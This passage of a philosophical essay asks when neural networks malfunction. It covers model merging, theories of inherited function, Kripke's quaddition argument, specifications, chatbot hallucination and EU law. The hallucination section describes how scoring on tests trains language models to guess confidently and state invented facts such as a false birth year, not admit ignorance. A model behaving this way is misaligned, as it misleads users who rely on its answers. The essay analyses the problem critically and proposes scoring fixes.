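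Removing the interaction did not repair the language models. In a small model that had collapsed, removing all of it near the output left the score on code unchanged. In a model with 7 billion weights, doing so recovered at most 4 per cent of the loss. Zhu concludes that the collapse comes from the separate effects of each parent's change, and that the interaction accompanies the collapse without causing it. If he is right, we should not expect to find the malfunctioning part of such a merge where the two changes interfere.

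Comparing activations seems more informative than comparing weights. *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse* examined all 28 pairings of eight fine-tuned models. None of its four measures of conflict between weights correlated significantly with the loss from merging, but the distance between the parents' last-layer activations did for four of the five merging methods. The weight measures were ratios or angles, which ignore the overall size of the changes. That may be why they did worse than Lee's score.

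In *Demystifying Mergeability*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used 28 measurements to predict the results of merging 190 pairs of image classifiers. On tasks left out of the fitting, the correlation between predicted and actual results ranged from about 0.45 to 0.70, depending on the model and the merging method. A large difference between the parents' gradients was the most consistent sign that a merge would go badly. The other useful signs varied by method, so Zhou and colleagues reject the idea that a network is simply mergeable or not. Consistent with this, TIES did worse than simple averaging for Sigrist and Waldis, but in the merge of mathematics and code at the start of the first section, it scored 67.2 on school mathematics, compared with 22.0 for simple averaging.

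### Three rules for inheriting functions

Selection-based theorists need a rule for which functions, if any, a merged component gets from its ancestors. They could adopt one of these:

- The sharing rule: the component inherits a function only if its counterparts in all the parents had it.
- The each-parent rule: the component inherits every function that any of its counterparts had.
- The fresh-start rule: the component inherits nothing, and gets functions only from selection that happens after the merge.

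The sharing rule fits Millikan's idea of copying, because averaging preserves any difference that all the parents share. Its result is also plausible for the merged Qwen network. Both parents were good at school mathematics, so if corresponding components did the mathematics in each, those components are supposed to do it in the merge and are malfunctioning. Biologists seem to reason similarly about crosses between species. *Beyond Haldane's rule* describes the sterility of many such hybrids as "hybrid dysfunction", which makes sense if selection favoured fertility in both parent species.

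Under the sharing rule, however, some components lose their functions even though merging leaves them unchanged. Suppose fine-tuning gave parent A a component for writing a certain programming language, while parent B kept the base model's values for those weights. Task arithmetic with both scales set to 1 copies A's component exactly into the merged model. If copies inherit functions, the component in the merged model should have one too.

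Merging also tends to damage components that only one parent has. *One Model to Translate Them All?* (2026) found that merging translation models suppresses features for writing a particular language, while the representation of meaning that the languages share survives better. We would naturally call this damage to the parts that write each language, but the sharing rule implies that those parts were not supposed to do anything specific to one language.

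The each-parent rule avoids this problem. It also fits the wording of some definitions. *A Domino Theory of Disease*, for example, defines a function by the effects through which items in a trait's lineage increased the fitness of the organism's ancestors. This definition doesn't require every ancestor to have benefited.

But the each-parent rule gives unit 1 in the |x| merge two opposite jobs, and it implies that networks that work very well contain malfunctions. In *Rethinking Heterogeneous LLM Merging*, Fan, Hou and colleagues (2026) merged language models of different sizes. They extended the smaller model, mostly with zeros, so that its weights lined up with the larger one's, then took between 2 and 4 per cent of the merge from one parent and the rest from the other. Their best merge of models with 14 and 32 billion weights averaged 75.25 per cent on sixteen tests, while the parents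 averaged 70.44 and 74.24. They had not matched the two models' units by role, so the each-parent rule would give many units in the merge a second job that they don't do. Those units would count as malfunctioning even though the merge outperforms both parents.

A defender could say that a component inherits a function only from a parent that contributed enough to that component. This would exclude a parent that contributed 2 per cent, but it wouldn't help with equal mixtures. Fan and colleagues report that nearly equal mixtures of their models often collapse.

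The fresh-start rule is simpler. Under this rule, merged weights have no functions because no process has yet kept them for anything they do. But averaging a network with an exact copy of itself gives the same network, and it would be absurd if this removed all its functions. The rule could make an exception for components that the merge leaves unchanged, but many components change only slightly, and it is hard to see why a difference in the fifth decimal place should decide whether a component keeps its functions. The rule also implies that nothing in a merged network can be malfunctioning when someone first runs it, even if the network answers every question with nonsense.

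Selection-based theorists would probably do better to judge each component separately. A component would then inherit a function from a parent if the merge contains enough of the structure that performed that function in the parent, and contains it because the parent had it. A's component for the programming language would keep its function, and a 2 per cent contribution would be too small to confer one. The failed |x| pair is a borderline case. "Enough" is vague, but the selection-based view already needs a similarly vague standard for damaged copies.

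### Selection among merges

Developers usually make several merges, test them on a validation set (examples held back for this purpose), and keep the best. Which merges persist therefore depends on what they do, and this counts as selection by Garson and Papineau's standard.

The "greedy soup" method, which Song and Zheng describe, selects networks by their effect as it merges them. It starts with one network and tries adding others to the average, keeping each only if it lowers the loss on the validation set. Suppose the loss starts at 0.50. Adding a second network lowers it to 0.46, so the second network stays. Adding a third raises it to 0.49, so the third is left out. The second network's weights contribute to the final average because adding them lowered the loss.

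Other methods evolve merges over many generations. *Sparsity-Aware Evolution for Model Merging* (2026) pairs models in a population at random and merges each pair into one offspring, which replaces a member of the population only if it scores higher. *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion* (2025) adds a method for choosing which models to pair, and uses merging to train networks from scratch. *Darwin Family* (2026) evolves the settings of the merge. It filters them using an estimate of quality that takes little compute, then builds a few of the most promising merges and tests them on reasoning problems. These methods usually measure fitness by performance on a validation set, according to *Model Merging* (2026).

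Merged networks get their weights from their parents, and the successful ones have offspring of their own, so Kingsbury's objection about reproduction doesn't apply to them. This process is closer to natural selection than gradient descent is.

Selection among merges keeps or discards whole networks, so it gives a component a function only if the component helped its network to be selected. If the validation set contains only mathematics problems, a component that helps with poetry survives because it is part of the selected network, not because it helps with poetry. A component that works equally well in every candidate also gains no function from this selection, since it gave none of them an advantage.

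Selection among merges also doesn't rescue the fresh-start rule. It gives new functions only to the merges that are selected, but the merges we most want to call broken are the ones developers test once and delete. Suppose two successful networks in an evolving population are merged, and the resulting network can't add. We can say that its adding component malfunctions only if the component inherited a function from the parent networks. So a selection-based theory needs an account of inheritance even where selection among merges is intense.

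### The same merges judged by use and by causal role

On the view that functions come from design and use, the merged Qwen network as a whole malfunctions if its makers wanted it to do mathematics. Its parts are harder to judge. Under the two-step definition, the units in the failed |x| merge have no deployment function because they contribute nothing.

Appealing to a component's type doesn't help much in identifying malfunctions. If the merging procedure fixes the type, as Krohs and Zimmer's account suggests, no part of a collapsed merge deviates from its type, because the merge followed the procedure exactly. A part can malfunction, however, if the maker has a plan for it. Someone who reorders B's units so that unit 1 will handle positive numbers has given unit 1 that function, and unit 1 malfunctions if a typing error then sets its weight to zero.

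This view also explains why losing an ability in a merge is sometimes welcome. When a developer merges the model that gives bad medical advice with a harmless one, the parts that produced harmful answers stop doing so. Those parts never had a function relative to what patients want from the model, so nothing has gone wrong. Any parts that still produce bad medical advice have no such function either, and they hinder the patients' purposes.

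If components have only causal roles, merging gives some of them new roles and leaves others with none. Unit 1 had a role in each parent and has none in the failed merge, and there is no further question about what it is supposed to do. Because causal roles are relative to a system, the part of the jointly trained oracle that scored zero alone can have a role in the complete oracle, where it helps to find the secret word, and lack that role in the base model.

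Causal roles can also guide merging. *CASS* (2026) measures how much each attention head and unit contributes to a task and uses the results to decide which components to preserve. The method does not require a theory of what the components are supposed to do, but a developer still has to choose the task, and a component that matters for one task may be expendable for another.

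## Which standard of correct performance applies

A test score shows how many of a network's answers match an answer key, but someone has to choose the key. The philosopher Saul Kripke gave the best-known argument that facts about a machine cannot settle this choice. In a 1982 passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science*, he observes that real machines give wrong answers when wires melt or gears slip. But a programmer might have planned to use the slipping gears, so a machine "that is malfunctioning for me is behaving perfectly for him". Whether it malfunctions depends on the program its designer intended.

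Kripke's book is mainly about what people mean by words such as "plus". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains his example of an odd rule called quaddition, which gives the sum of two numbers if both are below 57, and 5 otherwise. Suppose developers train a network on all 3,249 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 56, and it learns to get every one right. They then ask it for 68 + 57, and it answers 5. This is a mistake if the network was supposed to add, because the sum is 125, but not if it was supposed to "quadd". The training examples don't determine which rule it was supposed to follow, because both rules give the same answers for all of them.

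According to Burgess (2016), in *Kripke on Functionalism*, Kripke's most important point is that we can't find the standard of correct performance by asking what a machine would do if none of its parts were broken, because we need to know what it is supposed to do before we can say which parts are broken. The weights that produce the 5 are faulty if our network should add, but fine if it should quadd. A machine therefore malfunctions only when considered as an implementation of a particular program. We rarely notice this, because people designed most of the machines we discuss and we know roughly what they wanted. It becomes obvious with an object that "just fell from the sky", such as the random file that happens to match a trained model.

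Stabler (1987), in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, replies that a small addition to the standard account of computing lets us say, without circularity, which function a physical system computes. Even if he is right, a network that computes quaddition may belong to someone who wanted it to add. *A Sceptical Paradox for Computational Artefacts* objects that appealing to the designer only moves the problem, because if Kripke's doubts about meaning are sound, nothing in the designer's head determines which function the designer had in mind either. But those doubts would apply to everything anyone means, so they give us no reason to prefer one standard for networks over another. Buechner (2018), in *Does Kripke's Argument Against Functionalism Undermine the Standard View*, raises the more practical question of which user of a computer gets to stipulate what it computes, and leaves it open.

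### Specifications

Engineers usually answer Kripke's question with a specification, a description of what a system has to do. The current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* reports the computer scientist Raymond Turner's view that a description becomes a specification when someone gives it "correctness jurisdiction" over an artefact. When a system doesn't match its specification, engineers revise the system, whereas scientists revise a model that doesn't match the system it describes. If an app that should block call centres starts blocking the owner's friends, the specification makes this a fault.

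In ordinary software, the customer's intention sets the standard for the specification, the specification for the algorithm, the algorithm for the code, and the code for the machine that runs it. Parts of this chain also exist for neural networks. The training program is ordinary code with a specification. The finished weights set a standard for the hardware, so a processor that multiplies 0.3 by 2 and gets 0.7 has malfunctioned.

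A trained network lacks the layer that would set a standard for its weights. Developers train a network to recognise boats because nobody can write down a rule that gives the right answer for every possible picture. They have labelled examples, which don't determine the right answer for other pictures, and perhaps a target such as "at least 95 per cent correct on 1,000 new pictures". A network that gets 960 right meets this target. Its other 40 answers are wrong according to the pictures' labels, but none violates the specification, which allows up to 50 errors on any of the pictures.

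A developer may also be tempted to set the target after seeing the results. Turner accepts that people revise specifications, for example when a system proves impossible to build. But if a developer lowers the target to whatever the network achieves, the target only describes what the network does and can't be used to judge whether it performs correctly.

Even with a complete specification, someone would still have to check whether the network meets it. According to Turner's *Computational Intention*, only experiments can establish that a physical device meets its specification. For a network with billions of weights, that mostly means testing samples of its behaviour.

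### Seven candidates

Without a complete specification, people judge networks by several other standards as well.

| Standard | Who sets it | What counts as failure | Which networks lack it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training objective | The developers who choose the loss and the data | A high loss on examples like the training data | Hand-built networks and random files. Merges have only their parents' objectives |
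| Developer's specification | The developers, ideally in advance | Anything the specification rules out | Random files, and networks whose makers never wrote one. Most trained networks lack a complete one |
| Editor's target | Whoever edits the weights | An edited entry that doesn't give the new answer | Networks that nobody has edited |
| Parents' performance | Whoever decides that a merge should match its parents | A score below the chosen parent, or below the parents' average | All networks except merges |
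| Deployer's purpose | The person or company that puts the network to work | Doing the deployer's job badly | Networks that nobody has deployed |
| User's task | The person using the network | Not giving the user what the task requires | Networks that nobody uses |
| Truth | The facts, once an output states something | A false statement | Networks whose outputs state nothing, such as one that picks moves in Go |

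A copy made for use shares the original's training objective but may have a different deployer and different users.

The training objective measures degrees of error, so it doesn't set a limit on acceptable error. A loss of 0.32 is worse than one of 0.26, but neither passes or fails until somebody chooses a threshold. Likewise, the parents' performance is only a point of comparison until somebody adopts it as a target. A merge that solves fewer mathematics problems than one of its parents disappoints a developer who wanted it to match that parent, but may not matter to one who wanted a poetry model.

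Truth differs from the other six standards because nobody can change it by choosing a new target, but whether an output is true still depends on a convention about what the outputs mean. The Stanford entry gives the example of an electronic gate that computes "and" or "or" depending on which voltages people read as "true". Similarly, if a perfect boat detector outputs 1 for a boat and a user reads 1 as "no boat", the user will be misled about every picture, even though the network hasn't changed.

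### Whether a fluent falsehood is a malfunction

Suppose someone asks a chatbot when an obscure chemist was born. It answers "1871" in a confident, well-written sentence, but the chemist was born in 1868.

Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, takes the proper function of language models to be filling in missing words, as in the cloze tests that the psychologist Wilson Taylor introduced in 1953. Some critics conclude from this function that the models cannot understand anything. Søgaard disagrees. A model can memorise only a small part of its training text, so it has to guess the rest, and he argues that guessing well requires a grasp of meaning.

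If the model's only function is to fill in words, the false birth year may not be a malfunction. Suppose the model has learned only that the chemist was born in one of fifty years, all equally likely, and gives each a probability of 2 per cent. No forecast could do better with that information, but if the model picks a year according to these probabilities, it will be wrong 98 per cent of the time.

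The usual training loss would also penalise the model for admitting ignorance. This loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that came next. If the text always states a year and the model gives the correct one a probability of 2 per cent, the loss is −ln 0.02, or about 3.9. If the model moves half of its probability to "an unknown year", the correct year gets 1 per cent and the loss rises to about 4.6. A component that keeps the model guessing years therefore helps it predict text, and performs its selection-based function when the model writes "1871".

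*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* defends the opposite reading, on which designers give a language model the proper function of producing true sentences relevant to particular queries. The essay compares the model to a thermostat whose display reads "The temperature is 70.3 F". The thermostat has no intentions, but its makers designed it to state truths, and it does so when it works as intended. On this reading, an accidental duplicate of a language model, with no designers and no training on human writing, would not tell anyone truths, and presumably wouldn't tell falsehoods either.

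By this standard, "1871" is a failure to perform a function, which is enough for a malfunction on the broad definition. The case is harder on Neander's stricter definition. A thermostat in good order may give the wrong reading because someone is holding a match under the sensor, and we would attribute the error to the match. Perhaps the chatbot's parts were also in good order but had no information about the chemist. Even so, the chatbot could have said that it didn't know. If it was supposed to avoid stating falsehoods as well as to state truths, the missing information excuses its failure to give the year but doesn't excuse inventing one.

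Designers also want chatbots to write stories and argue for assigned positions, so producing true sentences can't be their function in every conversation. It is a plausible function for a chatbot sold as a source of factual answers.

The two readings are compatible. Coelho Mollo and Millière's distinction between proximate and ultimate functions allows a model to have the function of stating truths *by* predicting words. The chatbot can then succeed at predicting words, its proximate function, and fail at stating truths, its ultimate function, with the same sentence.

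Recent research helps explain why the two differ. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that pre-training would lead to some falsehoods even if the text contained no errors. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear there only once, they expect a pre-trained model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. They also argue that later training and testing make these falsehoods persist, because most popular tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 2 per cent chance of being right earns 0.02 points on average, so guessing always has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance.

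They propose telling the model a confidence threshold t and taking away t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. If the model is right with probability p, a guess then earns on average:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score is above zero only when the probability p that the answer is right is greater than the threshold t. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A guess that is 90 per cent likely to be right scores 0.6 on average, while one that is 50 per cent likely to be right loses 1.

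Training a model to score well on the usual tests may strengthen some components because they make it guess. Those components would do exactly what training kept them for, but they would defeat the purpose for which developers sell the model. Looking for a broken part to explain the false birth year would therefore be a mistake, and changing the scoring would be more useful.

### A merge that scores 70

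The same score can also meet one standard and fail another. Suppose developers merge two models fine-tuned from the same base. On 100 mathematics questions, the base gets 55 right, the parents get 80 and 60, and the merged model gets 70. A company that wants to use the merged model for homework help requires 75.

The merge beats the base by 15 points and the weaker parent by 10. It matches the parents' average, but falls 10 points short of the better parent and 5 short of what the company requires. If we judge its answers by truth alone, 30 are wrong. The merge has no training objective of its own, and no editor's target because nobody has edited it.

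The merged model scored 10 points below the better parent, which gives the developers a reason to look for something to repair. A component that solved certain problems in that parent may have survived the merge but been damaged. The score doesn't show that this happened, but matching the parents' average doesn't rule it out. The merged model might fail 20 questions that the better parent could answer and answer 10 that only the weaker parent could, which would also give a score of 70. To call the loss a malfunction, the developers would need to find the component and have some account of why it inherited its function.

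The company's verdict is a reason to replace the merge whether or not anything is broken. If the company only needs mathematics, it can use the parent that scores 80. If it chose the merge because the weaker parent is good at explaining things to children, it may need a different merge. The verdict is also less certain than it looks, because a score of 70 on 100 questions has a standard error of about 4.6 points, and the merge might reach 75 on another set of similar questions. With 1,000 questions, the standard error would be about 1.4 points, and a shortfall of 5 points would be much harder to attribute to chance.

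A low score alone is not enough to assign blame. If the developers advertised a score of 75, they misled the company. If they published the score of 70 and the company deployed the merge anyway, the company is responsible for ignoring its own requirement. The network and any malfunction in it are the same in both cases.

The total score may also not reflect how the network is used. Suppose 50 of the questions are algebra and 50 are geometry, and the merged network gets 45 of the algebra questions and 25 of the geometry questions right. For a tutor who teaches only algebra, the network is right 90 per cent of the time, and by the standard of that task there may be nothing to fix.

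### Whether software can malfunction

Some philosophers would deny that the merge could malfunction in the plain sense, because it is software. Floridi and colleagues, who blame the factorial program's wrong answers on its design, say that an artefact *dysfunctions* if it is less reliable or effective than we can justifiably expect for its type. A cheap dart gun that often misses doesn't dysfunction if other guns of the same model miss just as often. Copies of a program all follow the same instructions, so one can do worse than the others, and thus dysfunction, only if the hardware fails.

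They do allow that a type of software can *misfunction* in a limited sense. The software must have a side effect that gives people a reason not to use it, and there must be, at least in principle, a comparable type that does the same job without the side effect. For example, a word processor might restart whenever a user switches to a right-to-left language and indents the text. If another word processor handles the same keystrokes without restarting, the first one misfunctions. The sense is limited because the fault still results from an error in the design or specification.

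Whether a side effect counts as a misfunction depends on whether it is avoidable. Floridi and colleagues say that a car with a horrible squeal misfunctions, but that an ordinary car doesn't misfunction by polluting, since burning fuel produces pollution. They add that this may change as clean cars become widely available at similar prices. Similarly, someone who thinks that a language model is only supposed to predict words could still call its invented birth years a misfunction if a comparable model avoids them by outputting "I don't know".

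The claim that copies can't dysfunction seems to apply to weights as well as to code. Identical copies of a network on sound hardware are equally good, and Floridi and colleagues would presumably attribute a flipped sign bit to the hardware. But they attribute every other fault to a design error, and nobody designs individual weights.

Suppose engineers run the same training program ten times from different random starting weights. Nine of the networks score about 76 per cent and the tenth scores 60. If the type is "network produced by this program", the tenth is less effective than we can justifiably expect for its type, so it dysfunctions by Floridi and colleagues' definition. They could reply that each set of weights is a separate type. The tenth network would then have a bad design, but it is hard to say who made the design error. The engineers used the same program and data that worked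 nine times, and they picked the starting weights at random. They would be at fault if they released the network without testing it, but that would not be a design error.

De Haas and Houkes reject the argument for software in general. They think it wrongly assumes "complete control" and also that software is self-contained. In practice, many people and programs help create and run software, so its performance can vary without any hardware failure or design error. According to a summary of their paper, questions about what failed, why, and who could have anticipated it "generally do not have a single, clear answer". This fits open language models well, since one company may train a model, a researcher edit it, a hobbyist merge it with another, and a shop deploy it with instructions that none of the others has seen.

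### How European law fixes a standard

Courts have to decide cases even without a settled theory of functions, and European Union law doesn't rely on one. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, as stated in the instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. It defines a serious incident as "an incident or malfunctioning" that directly or indirectly leads to certain harms, including death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The Act doesn't define malfunctioning, and the words "an incident or" mean that a harmful event can qualify even if nothing malfunctioned.

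The Act also assigns the provider's duties to anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system, if the system remains high-risk. A modification is substantial if the provider's original assessment did not foresee it and it affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Most of the Act's rules for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing many of them, until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

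The new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, and counts software as a product. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. If a claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use, the court must presume a defect unless the defendant rebuts it. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it counts as its manufacturer, but can avoid liability by proving that the defect lies in a part the modification didn't affect. An editor who changed one matrix might be able to prove this, but it would be much harder for someone who merged two networks, because merging changes nearly all the weights.

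### Rules for conflicts between standards

The law's reliance on intended purpose suggests that, in general, a network malfunctions only relative to a stated purpose. This *stated-purpose rule* explains how the merge that scores 70 can fail the company and still suit the algebra tutor. Under this rule, as in Kripke's view, malfunction is a relation between a machine and something outside it.

Taken literally, however, the rule lets people avoid failure by stating very little. A company could sell a medical chatbot "for entertainment only", and its dangerous advice would not count as a failure. Stated purposes also leave out what everybody takes for granted. Nobody who releases a recipe chatbot states that its recipes shouldn't poison people. Floridi and colleagues discuss a camera that takes good pictures but burns the photographer. They argue that no list of harms to avoid could be complete,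 so avoiding burns is better described as a constraint on how the camera performs its function than as part of the function. The Product Liability Directive deals with the same problem by using the safety people are entitled to expect as its standard.

The rule also conflicts with the selection-based view, which holds that training can give a component a function that nobody has stated. It works better as a requirement that anyone who claims a network malfunctions should say which purpose, training history or other standard they are judging it by, whether or not its makers wrote that standard down. Others can check a claim with a stated standard, such as "the model fails to give the facts that the company sells it to give".

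A *latest-event rule* would instead rank the standards by date, so that the most recent training, edit, merge or deployment determines what a network is supposed to do. This gives sensible results for simple conversions. BERT learned to guess hidden words, but after a developer fine-tunes it to judge grammar, we assess it by the new task. After someone edits a model to answer "Canberra", the answer "Sydney" is a failure even though earlier training rewarded it.

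The rule does badly when the latest event was the mistake. If an edit about Prince accidentally changes the model's answers about another musician, the edit is the latest event, but nobody thinks it set a new standard for answers about the other musician. For a collapsed merge, the rule has the same problem as the fresh-start rule for inheritance. If a vandal edits a medical model to recommend a dangerous dose, the rule implies that the model is supposed to recommend that dose.

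The latest event in a model's history may also leave the model unchanged. Søgaard imagines a pre-trained model that fine-tuning doesn't change because it was already optimal. He objects that on Coelho Mollo and Millière's view, the fine-tuned model could refer to the world while an identical model that was never fine-tuned could not. Since people constantly copy and back up models, he thinks this leads to absurd results. The case is also awkward for the latest-event rule, which would give the two models different standards. Someone who thinks that functions come from use can accept that identical models have different standards, because a company that deploys a model gives it a new job without changing its weights. But it is hard to see why a training run that changed nothing should give a model a new standard.

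The rule becomes more plausible if a later event replaces an earlier standard only for the parts and tasks that someone meant it to change. The edit about Prince then leaves the other musician's entry under its old standard, and a merge keeps the old standards for whatever its maker hoped to preserve. But the vandal meant to change the dose, so the vandal's edit would still set a new standard. To exclude it, we have to say who is entitled to set standards, and we can't work that out from the order of events. The order also doesn't settle which standard applies when a shop deploys a chatbot to discourage refunds and a customer then uses it to get one, because the customer's question is the latest event only until the shop's next instruction.
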